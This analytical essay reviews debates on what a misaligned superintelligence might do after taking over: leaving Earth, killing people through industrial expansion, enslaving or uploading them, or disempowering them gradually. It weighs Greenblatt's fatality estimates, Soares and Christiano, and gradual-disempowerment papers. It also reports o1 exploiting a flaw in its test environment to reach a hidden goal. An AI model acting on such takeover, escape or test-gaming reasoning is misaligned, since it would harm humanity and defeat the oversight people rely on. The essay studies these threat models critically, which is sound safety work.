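**People could build a rival.** Soares argues that people who have made one superintelligence could make another, and that the first AI would find it easier to kill them than to defend everything it builds against whatever they make next. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher, adds that an AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person.

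If Shulman is right, the AI has an alternative to killing people that takes few resources. But it would have to keep guards on Earth to stop people from building advanced AI, so it wouldn't really have left. People might run most of their own affairs, but the AI would have the final say over their technology. This outcome belongs with mild AI rule on a grid of outcomes.

The threat to the departed AI from a rival AI built on Earth would probably shrink with time. If the departed AI's industry doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years, and a newly built rival would have trouble catching up. The departed AI therefore has most reason to fear people around the time it leaves.

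**Developers would try again.** Yudkowsky imagines an OpenAI model that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider that a failure and build another model. A company gets nothing from an AI that has left, so it would also change the training to make the next one stay.

Even if one misaligned AI left peacefully, later ones might not. If each new system had a 90% chance of leaving peacefully, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be about 35%. One AI's departure would settle humanity's future only if no more such systems were built, either because people decided to stop or because the AI left a guard behind to stop them.

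### The argument about sunlight

An AI that left Earth would probably stay near the Sun. According to *On Eating the Sun* (2025), the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. It is eight light-minutes away, while the next star is more than four light-years away. An AI that went into space for energy might surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

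Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster, say the solar system is so large that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky disputes this in a 2024 essay for MIRI. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce its energy by about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he would need a reason to, and the AI would likewise need a reason to leave the gap.

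Keeping a gap open for sunlight to reach Earth would also take some work. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep drifting into the gap. Their heat could also overheat Earth if the AI didn't direct it carefully.

Yudkowsky says the comparison with Arnault is meant to refute only the step from "the solar system is large" to "Earth is safe". It doesn't show that a superintelligence wouldn't care about people, which he argues separately. An AI that did care wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

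Some critics reply that Arnault does give money to charity, and that people would be asking to keep what they already have, unlike a stranger asking him for $77. They would be more like the founder of a tiny company that Arnault took over and made enormously profitable, who asks to keep receiving the $77 a year it used to earn. Many owners would agree, but out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, and Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that has neither.

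Christiano's reply, made a year before Yudkowsky's essay, is stronger because it questions the assumption that the AI would have no motive to spare people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI with many messy preferences might care about people to a similarly tiny degree. Sparing them would take so few resources that even a very weak preference could decide whether the AI does it. For the same reason, a slight dislike of people could lead it not to spare them.

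The size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spare Earth, but it means a weaker reason would be enough. Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but expects it to prefer an improved copy to the people alive now. Neither side has much evidence about what a superintelligence would prefer, and Christiano himself puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%.

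An AI that didn't care about people at all might still spare them as a precaution. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that if humanity succeeds in building aligned AI, it should later run many simulations of worlds where a misaligned AI takes over. Any simulated AI that spares its humans would get ten real planets. An AI that had just taken over the real world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated. An AI that wanted as many planets as possible should therefore spare Earth if it put the chance of being simulated above 1 in 11.

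Soares objects that humanity's chance of success may be so small that the AI can ignore it, and that the survivors may prefer to use their planets for something else. The AI would also have to commit before it became clever enough to tell a simulation from reality.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* similarly argues that an AI that expected to meet alien civilisations might keep its makers alive to show that it could be trusted. The post acknowledges that an AI might find it easier to kill people and fake the evidence, and that "preserved" people might live in conditions nobody would want. These arguments give possible reasons for restraint, but they apply only to an AI with particular beliefs about simulators or aliens.

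### What would make these outcomes last

An AI that shares Earth with people will keep leaving them alone only if its demand for resources levels off. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely for an AI with many goals, because a single goal that it can never fully satisfy would give it a use for all the remaining resources. Even an AI that only wanted a car to be red could use more and more resources to make sure nobody ever repainted it. If an AI had 20 independent goals, each with a 90% chance of being easy to satisfy, the chance that all 20 were easy to satisfy would be about 12%.

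This reasoning assumes that the AI would act on even its weakest unsatisfied goal whenever it could. Grace doubts that useful systems have to work that way, and points out that goals can be limited in time. Someone who cares mostly about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended AI preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger does little harm when food is easy to get. Developers could reduce the danger from such preferences by satisfying them.

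Yudkowsky's evidence that AI systems won't be easily satisfied comes from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program and had that copy print the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that a model would keep gathering resources after finishing its task, which is what would crowd people out.

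| | AI shares Earth and ignores people | AI leaves Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts if | Its use of land, water and energy levels off, and it doesn't fear a rival | It can support itself in space, leaves Earth enough sunlight, and nobody builds an AI that stays and takes over |
| Evidence for | Systems with spare computing power stop when their task is done | Factories in space make their own chips and parts |
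| Evidence against | Systems keep acquiring computing power that their tasks don't need | AI still depends on chip plants on Earth, or developers replace each system that leaves |

The time horizon matters for both columns. The industry in the example, which doubles every year, would grow from one gigawatt to about a thousand in the first decade, and people might notice little. A ten-year forecast that the AI would leave them alone could therefore be correct, even though the industry's waste heat would be changing the climate ten years later.

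## Testing the claim that a victorious AI would kill or enslave people

Suppose a misaligned AI takes over instead of settling for trade or leaving Earth. People can no longer stop it, so what happens to them depends on what it wants and what it needs from them. The claims about killing and enslavement need separate tests, because an AI could have a strong reason for one and no reason for the other.

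### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would burn living things for energy as well as using the Sun. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning the plants and animals in a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The extra energy might let the AI's probes reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

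Soares argues that we keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their atoms into anything more useful to us, so their survival may not show that the strong let the weak live. A capable enough AI could turn our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't need to be paid. Horses that nobody needs for work survive because some people like them. For people to survive in the same way, an AI would have to like having them around more than it liked whatever it could build from them.

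MIRI's *The Problem* describes three routes to extinction:

- Resource extraction: people live on air, water, food and sunlight, which an AI could use for almost any other goal.
- Competition for control: people could build a rival AI.
- Infrastructure proliferation: machines that copy themselves could give off enough heat and waste to make Earth uninhabitable within months.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tells a story that ends in the third way. In The Spectator's summary, an AI called Sable covers so much of the sky with solar cells that crops fail. Its tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil. At that rate, one generator would become nearly 17 million in a day. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that if AI systems use the world's resources without caring about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

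Heat and waste are the hardest of these dangers to dismiss, because an AI that builds as fast as it can will ruin the climate unless it deliberately slows down or moves people somewhere safe. In a reply to Soares, Christiano also considers this more likely and more important than the AI surrounding the Sun. By contrast, an AI could stop people from creating a rival by guarding them instead of killing them, and the energy in their bodies is tiny compared with the Sun's.

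All of this assumes that the AI wouldn't care about people at all. Soares acknowledges that the argument needs this further step, which he thinks is probably true. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as fully aligning it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify that further step in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems take over, Greenblatt expects about 50% of people to die on average and estimates about a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but the notes include the reasoning behind the estimates.

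Greenblatt considers three causes of death: industrial expansion, killing as a means to power, and an active wish to kill. Industrial expansion contributes most. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that it would kill everyone if the AI systems had no motive to spare people. But like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks a tiny motive might be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the AI systems could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

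The AI's motive for keeping people alive could come from its own preferences or from others who would reward it for doing so, such as aliens it expects to meet. Greenblatt also includes "acausal trade", in which parties who can't communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal.

The estimate for industrial expansion goes as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a tiny motive to spare people.
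2. There is a 20% chance that a tiny motive isn't enough. The chance that a motive exists and works is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which Greenblatt rounds to 70%.
3. There is a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which would usually be enough. This cuts the 20% in the previous step to about 15% and raises the result to 72%.
4. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which raises it a little more, to about 75%.

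This leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone, which equals the chance of no motive at all in the first step. Averaged over all outcomes, industry kills about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that, other cases with very many deaths for 7, and cases with fewer deaths for about 7.

An AI might also kill people to take power or to keep it. A fairly weak AI is more likely to do this, because it can't be sure of winning otherwise. Failed attempts by other AI systems to take power could also kill many people. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects this second cause to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

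Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them. Training data is full of information about people, so an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Chance of very many deaths, including extinction | Average share of people killed |
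|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% | About 30% |
| Killing to gain or keep power | 5% | No figure | About 25% |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | 8% | No figure |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, or "about 25%". Adding them counts some futures twice, since an AI could have more than one sufficient reason to kill everyone. If the causes were independent, the chance that none of them led to extinction would be 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 77.5%, so the chance of extinction would be 22.5%. The difference is too small to matter for guesses this rough.

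In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, for a total of about 50%.

Greenblatt doesn't derive the 35%, but the other figures roughly reproduce it. In cases without human extinction, industry kills about 16% of people on average (14 points spread over 85% of cases), and killing for power kills about 21% (20 points over 95%). If an active wish to kill adds 3%, the share of people who survive all three causes is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, and 36% die.

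### When a small motive isn't enough

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI with a tiny motive to spare people might still let industry kill them:

- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay loses it much more than a millionth of what it values. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.
- Several AI systems are racing for resources and can't agree to slow down.
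- The AI makes a mistake or never gets round to helping. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, however cheap they are.

Competition between AIs can turn a negligible loss into a large one. Suppose two equal AI industries double in size every month. If one stops growing for a month to move people to safety, the other ends up twice its size, and the first industry's share of the total falls from a half to a third. Saving humanity would barely reduce what the two industries have together, but it would greatly reduce the share held by the one that stopped to do it.

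A tiny motive may also secure very little for people. An AI could keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans, or upload them by scanning their brains and running them as software. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably also take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and uploading perhaps a trillionth. A tiny motive also gives people little protection from an AI that needs to kill them to win or wants them dead.

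A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the galaxies within reach could still be a whole galaxy, which the AI might prefer to Earth.

Another commenter calculates that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable, about 8,000 kg, could in principle perform around 10³⁹ operations a second. All of today's computers would need about three billion years to perform as many operations as that matter could in one second. For eight billion people, the matter needed would be about one part in 93 billion of Earth's mass. An AI's decision could therefore depend on whether it cares about the absolute loss, which is enormous, or the loss as a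 share of the total, which is tiny.

Greenblatt replies that a small motive, in the estimate's sense, means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even when that is a lot in absolute terms. Many people have preferences like this, and Greenblatt points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. This answers the objection, but it makes the 85% harder to defend because the AI must have a particular kind of preference.

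Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic during the discussion and raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. In the same comment, Greenblatt put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% also refers to industry alone, the chances of such an outcome from the three causes now add up to 34%.

### Disagreements about the numbers

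Christiano gave a similar figure, a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions, but for different reasons. He thought the most likely reason was conflict between AI systems, which might have to grow quickly or seize people's resources to win. Weak AI systems might also kill people during the takeover, for example by carrying out threats. Or an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. Christiano thought each of these was more likely than Soares's case, in which the AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources.

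Soares's argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. For example, an AI that cared a little about people might still kill most of them if it was at war with another AI.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks a takeover would probably kill either almost nobody or everybody. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or be exterminated because they were a threat. He adds that defences tend to keep deaths low until they collapse. Hospitals do this in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few accidents kill an intermediate share.

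Greenblatt's average doesn't by itself conflict with this. An average of 50% could mean that half of humanity dies in every case, or that everyone dies in half the cases and nobody dies in the rest. But if only the extremes are possible, that average implies a chance of extinction near 50%, which is twice Greenblatt's estimate of that chance.

Levin's argument about resistance is strong for an AI that has to fight while people still have working armies, but weaker for one that gains control gradually. Greenblatt points out that in the race ending of *AI 2027*, by the time the AI killed people, doing so barely improved its chances of success, and killing them earlier would have provoked a response. An AI in that position wouldn't need to exterminate people to defeat them. The comparison with airliners also has little bearing on an AI that can choose when to stop.

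Levin's own probabilities, which don't assume a takeover, are 29% for extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8% for the death of between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% for the death of less than 1%. Levin concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. One gets this figure by counting only the first two outcomes as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the second ((29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%).

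That calculation leaves out takeovers in which almost everyone survives. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points (the 10 is an invented figure), the average would be 33 / 47, or 70%.

**How likely is any motive to spare people?** A commenter on Redwood Research's post accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument but gives at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care "even a little bit", compared with Greenblatt's 85%. The commenter gives about 1% to the AI caring because of preferences it picks up in training. The commenter argues that making an AI care about people in the right way would require alignment to go very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. An AI that cared in the wrong way might be content with crude simulated humans who praise it all day.

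The commenter gives another 1% to acausal trade with humans in parallel histories where alignment succeeded, reasoning that those humans would have too little to offer. The commenter gives 5–10% to trade with aliens, who would have to care about humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy beings as a substitute.

With this figure in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance of extinction from industry rises from 15% to roughly 85–90%, because Greenblatt thinks industry would kill everyone if there were no motive to spare them. This estimate doesn't allow for AI systems that don't want to expand.

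One reason *The Problem* gives for the low figure is that most of the goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life. But a count of possible goals gives a probability only if each is equally likely. Developers don't draw goals at random, and they train their systems on human writing, but they don't fully understand what that training produces. Current models often show something like kindness, which is some evidence for a motive, but we can't infer from it what would remain after a model had become far more capable and reconsidered its goals.

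Greenblatt's figure of 25% for an AI killing people to help it take power draws partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. Critics reply that coup leaders want subjects to rule and that governments may impose sanctions on regimes that commit massacres. They argue that an AI with its own robots would have neither reason to hold back. Greenblatt answers that some human rulers also need few citizens, because their wealth comes from minerals, and that avoiding bloodshed is still often the best way to win.

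Another commenter suggests that an AI might start a nuclear war, since people have already built the weapons and machines would withstand the aftermath better than people would. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Unless the AI then killed the survivors, that would be one of the intermediate outcomes Levin considers unlikely.

### When forced labour would be worthwhile

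An AI has a reason to force people to work only if they can do something it wants, if forcing them takes fewer resources than paying them, and if no machine can do the work more cheaply. Suppose an AI needs people to maintain its power stations. A day's work is worth 10 units to it, and the other figures are also invented:

| Who does the work | What the AI gives up per day |
|---|---|
| Forced worker | 5 units: 2 for food and shelter, 3 for guards and sabotage |
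| Paid worker | 6 units |
| Robot | 40 units at first, halving every two years |

Forced labour is the AI's best choice at first, but only by a small margin. If guards and sabotage took more than 4 units, the AI would do better to pay the workers. The workers could also refuse to work unless paid in advance, as people do in Thompson's model.

Robots become worthwhile after four years, when they take 10 units, and match forced workers after six. From then on the AI has no reason to make anyone work. An AI that could design better robots might reach that point much sooner. Enslavement is therefore most plausible just after a takeover, while the AI still needs human labor for its chip plants and power stations. It would belong on a list of outcomes for the next few years, but it would last a century only if the AI had some other motive.

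Even then, the AI might enslave only a small minority of people. If it needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6% of humanity, which leaves open what would happen to the other 99.4%.

An AI might still want something from people other than manual work. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers whether an AI would value people's advice because they think differently from it. In chess, a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. A superintelligence that wanted different perspectives could design AI minds that were more varied than human minds and used less energy.

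Using people as batteries, as the machines do in the film *The Matrix*, wouldn't work well either. A human body can't give off more energy than it takes in as food, so an AI would get more energy by burning the food.

Enslavement could last longer if an AI wanted something that only humans could supply. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the supplement, gives the example of an AI that loves a peculiar kind of symmetry found in human bodies. This AI would have no reason to let people live as they liked, and it could clone the most symmetrical person, breed or engineer even more symmetrical ones, and store them using few resources. People have treated chickens similarly, breeding some to grow such large breasts that they can't walk.

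This is a good argument against expecting freedom from an AI that merely finds people useful, but it doesn't apply to one that spares people because it cares about them slightly and they take up few resources. Keeping people captive for the sake of symmetry also isn't slavery in the ordinary sense, because nobody has to work.

### What could happen to survivors

People who survived a takeover could live in very different conditions. In one of the better cases, the AI might leave them a reserve, on Earth or elsewhere, where they ran their own affairs within limits it enforced. It might instead keep them as dependants, with plenty of food and entertainment but few decisions to make. If its industry had ruined the planet, they might live in shelters.

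*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, argues that a slight preference for keeping people would more likely produce something distorted. Many people who want to preserve nature would still get rid of malaria mosquitoes if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might grant people's wishes without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might upload everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, where the first person to master the software would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. The examples show that an AI that cares a little about people could produce many different outcomes, but they don't establish what share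 of the possible outcomes is bad.

Uploading also makes it harder to say whether an AI has killed people or spared them. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection, and applies the same test to drastic changes to someone's mind.

| What happens to people | Can they run their own lives? | Does Greenblatt count it as death? |
|---|---|---|
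| They govern themselves in a reserve | Yes, within the AI's limits | No |
| The AI keeps them in comfort | Only as far as it allows | No |
| They live in shelters | Perhaps, once conditions improve | No |
| They agree to uploading, and the AI runs the uploads | Depends on the simulation | No |
| The AI uploads them without consent | Depends on the simulation | Yes, unless they would accept it on reflection |
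| The AI stores uploads and never runs them | No | Yes |
| The AI rewires their minds to approve of it | No | Yes |
| The AI keeps them alive in misery | No | No, but it may be worse |

These rules can change an estimate a good deal, because two people who both expect an AI to store human minds and sell them to aliens could still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct. One participant in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects an AI that wanted to trade humanity to aliens to store people digitally, because stored minds would appeal to the widest range of buyers. Some might want free humans, others a zoo, and others only something to study. Greenblatt replies that rounding people up to scan them would delay the AI about as much as moving them into shelters, and that giving them a star later would take a negligible share of its resources. Soares also considers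 it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens.

Fates worse than death need their own entry because "alive" and "dead" don't describe what is bad about them. In Greenblatt's main example, an AI might threaten to torture people to extract something from someone who values human welfare, and might then carry out the threat. Greenblatt doubts that anyone would care enough about a powerless group of humans for this to happen, but doesn't rule it out.

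Every outcome in the table involves human disempowerment, whatever the death toll, because a takeover by definition leaves AI systems with effectively all power. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes both extinction and humanity's loss of control over its future as ways a takeover could be a catastrophe. Greenblatt agrees that a takeover that people survived would still be very bad, and doubts that moderate disagreements over the death toll should change what anyone does.

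People could live comfortably under an AI and still be under its control. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we shouldn't want to be the pets of superintelligent machines, even kind ones. A pet may have a better life than a stray, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. People in a reserve would have far more say over their daily lives than people kept as pets, but the AI could change either arrangement without their consent.

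## Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen if companies, governments and individuals, each for their own reasons, made a long series of ordinary decisions to replace people with AI.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much, though far from all, of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. One is that people deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these systems can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

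The dependence is clearest in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. If AI could do nearly all mental work, there might be no other tasks for them to move to.

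A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that used AI for policing would need its citizens even less.

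Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep a harmful ideology going even if its human followers fared badly.

### One example in the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how the economy serves people. Consumers in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas, mostly working for their own benefit, keep a huge supply chain running. The continuation of this example below is invented.

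Suppose AI systems and robots replace the people who plan the harvest, drive the trucks and serve the coffee. Coffee gets cheaper at first, but the former workers buy less of it because they have lost their wages. Data centre operators can now pay more than coffee companies for land and electricity, so some farms close.

The workers ask their government for help. It used to collect income tax from them, and a drivers' strike would have emptied the shops within days. Now most of its revenue comes from AI companies, and a strike wouldn't stop anything. The workers can still vote, so the government may help them, but it loses less by delaying than it used to, and the AI companies lobby against the tax that would fund that help.

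The workers then try to win over the public. Most of what voters read and watch now comes from AI systems that companies run to hold people's attention, and many voters turn to AI for advice and companionship. The workers' campaign against automation has to compete with a lot of well-funded material that presents automation as progress. If voters lose interest, the government has even less reason to act, and companies replace more workers.

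A generous government could break this cycle by paying everyone a basic income. People could afford coffee again, but they would depend on the state for their money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. When one institution is used to correct another, everything depends on the correcting institution, which is also under pressure from AI.

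Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but decide less and less of what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art than ever and reach more people, yet have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy even though the economy as a whole is rich. Relative disempowerment is easier to miss, because growth and public services could both be improving while it happens.

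### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

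A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system whose effects quickly reach everything, while an accumulative catastrophe starts with many ordinary systems that each affect only part of society, and their effects gradually combine.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and badly secured household devices give criminals a way into important networks. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. A society without these earlier problems might have recovered, but in the story markets crash, governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

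One objection to this story is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can spread worldwide, but it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

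Kasirzadeh's story ends in an obvious collapse, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe might never cause one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control", which it classifies as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. They are better listed as separate outcomes, because the first leaves society in ruins while the second may leave it prosperous.

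The standard takeover argument is built around a single seizure of power, so it doesn't cover cases where people lose control without any AI trying to take power. Carlsmith's longer version has the same gap, because it counts only power that people lose to AI systems seeking it in unintended ways. If people lost the same amount of power because companies and ministries deliberately delegated it to AI systems, that loss would add nothing to Carlsmith's estimate.

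Testing each system separately doesn't detect a gradual loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that society hands over decisions in 200 steps, and each step removes 2% of the influence people still have. No single step would count as a takeover, and each new system would pass a safety test that checked whether it could disempower humanity on its own. After all 200 steps, people would have 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, of their original influence.

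### The missing outcome of lasting poverty

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh criticises Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne for leaving lasting low welfare off their list of existential risks. She argues that if people had to compete with AI systems for resources, the average person's welfare could fall so low that the outcome would be on a par with extinction or loss of autonomy.

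Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves this out, but they doubt that it is likely compared with extinction. Their model, which they call naive, has three futures: people and AI systems coexist peacefully, people control AI systems, or AI systems control people. They find it hard to see how people could stay poor for long in the first two, although people could conceivably spend so much on controlling AI that they had little left to live on. In the third, they think people would stay poor only if the AI systems intended it. If competition for resources gave AI systems a reason to push people down to subsistence, it would seem to give them a reason to push people below subsistence too.

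The three futures are not exhaustive. Two yes/no questions show what is missing:

| Do people control AI systems? | Do AI systems control people? | What could be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Human control, whether by everyone or by a small group |
| No | Yes | AI control |
| Yes | Yes | Each side controls the other in some areas |
| No | No | Peaceful coexistence, war, separation, extinction, or markets and institutions that nobody directs |

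Cappelen and colleagues' model leaves out the third row and most of the fourth. Gradual disempowerment could end in the last entry of the fourth row, where AI systems do nearly all the work and nobody, human or AI, is in charge of the result. If "AI control" were defined broadly enough to include such a world, low welfare would no longer require an AI that intended it, because high prices for land and energy can make people poor without anyone intending that.

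Their doubt about subsistence is more persuasive. Suppose a family's income is four times what it spends on necessities. If its income grows by 2% a year while demand from AI companies raises the price of land, energy and food by 7% a year, the family can no longer afford necessities after about 29 years. Poverty would then be a stage on the way to death, as Cappelen and colleagues suspect. Poverty could last much longer if something kept incomes above a minimum, such as a government payment that rose with the price of food. Lasting low welfare deserves its own entry if such a minimum is likely to hold, and gradual disempowerment is a reason to doubt that it would.

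Vredenburgh also argues that accumulative risk weakens the survival stories. Even if the science proved too hard for AI to become extremely powerful, widespread use of weaker AI could still make society fragile. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their time horizon is long, so AI able to cause extinction within centuries would not count as having stayed weak. This keeps their list consistent but makes that survival story much harder to confirm, because someone who saw AI progress stop in 2030 couldn't conclude that humanity had survived that way.

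In another of the survival stories, a ban stops AI research, and Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident could lead to one. Vredenburgh doubts that accumulative risk would produce such a warning in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. A precautionary rule against actions with a high enough chance of very serious harm has a similar weakness, because each new use of AI adds only a little risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but reply that in principle a decision-maker should also count how each year's use of AI makes later use more likely and harder to reverse.

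### Could people keep control?

**Owners.** Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people could lose their wages and still own the economy. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition should push those wages down because anyone can copy an AI worker, and governments can tax whatever remains. People wouldn't need to understand the new economy because AI could invest for them. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated but remain in human hands.

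A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies in the comments that property depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that someone who owns property in name may have no control over it. The British tax authority collects money for "His Majesty", but the monarch no longer decides how to use it. People who live on investments are also more exposed than people who can work. A pensioner who loses their pension might starve, whereas a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage.

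In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author, compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud makes the same point about kings, who started with absolute power and became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's post objects that kings didn't lose power so quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up their powers with those examples in mind. The aristocrats are therefore the better comparison. Their history shows that owners can fall behind, but they lost influence to other people, so it doesn't show that AI systems would be the ones to gain.

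**AI advisers.** Davidson's other main argument is that aligned AI could warn people and represent them. Presidents and chief executives could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and they would have strong reason to act on the answer. Delegating decisions to such an AI might increase people's control over the results, because the AI would be better than people at getting them what they want.

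The co-author replies that most AI systems would serve institutions, not individuals. An AI that worked for the US government as a whole might leave officials with nothing to do but approve its decisions, while one that served only the president would turn the republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. The co-author answers that leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. Better AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how power works today.

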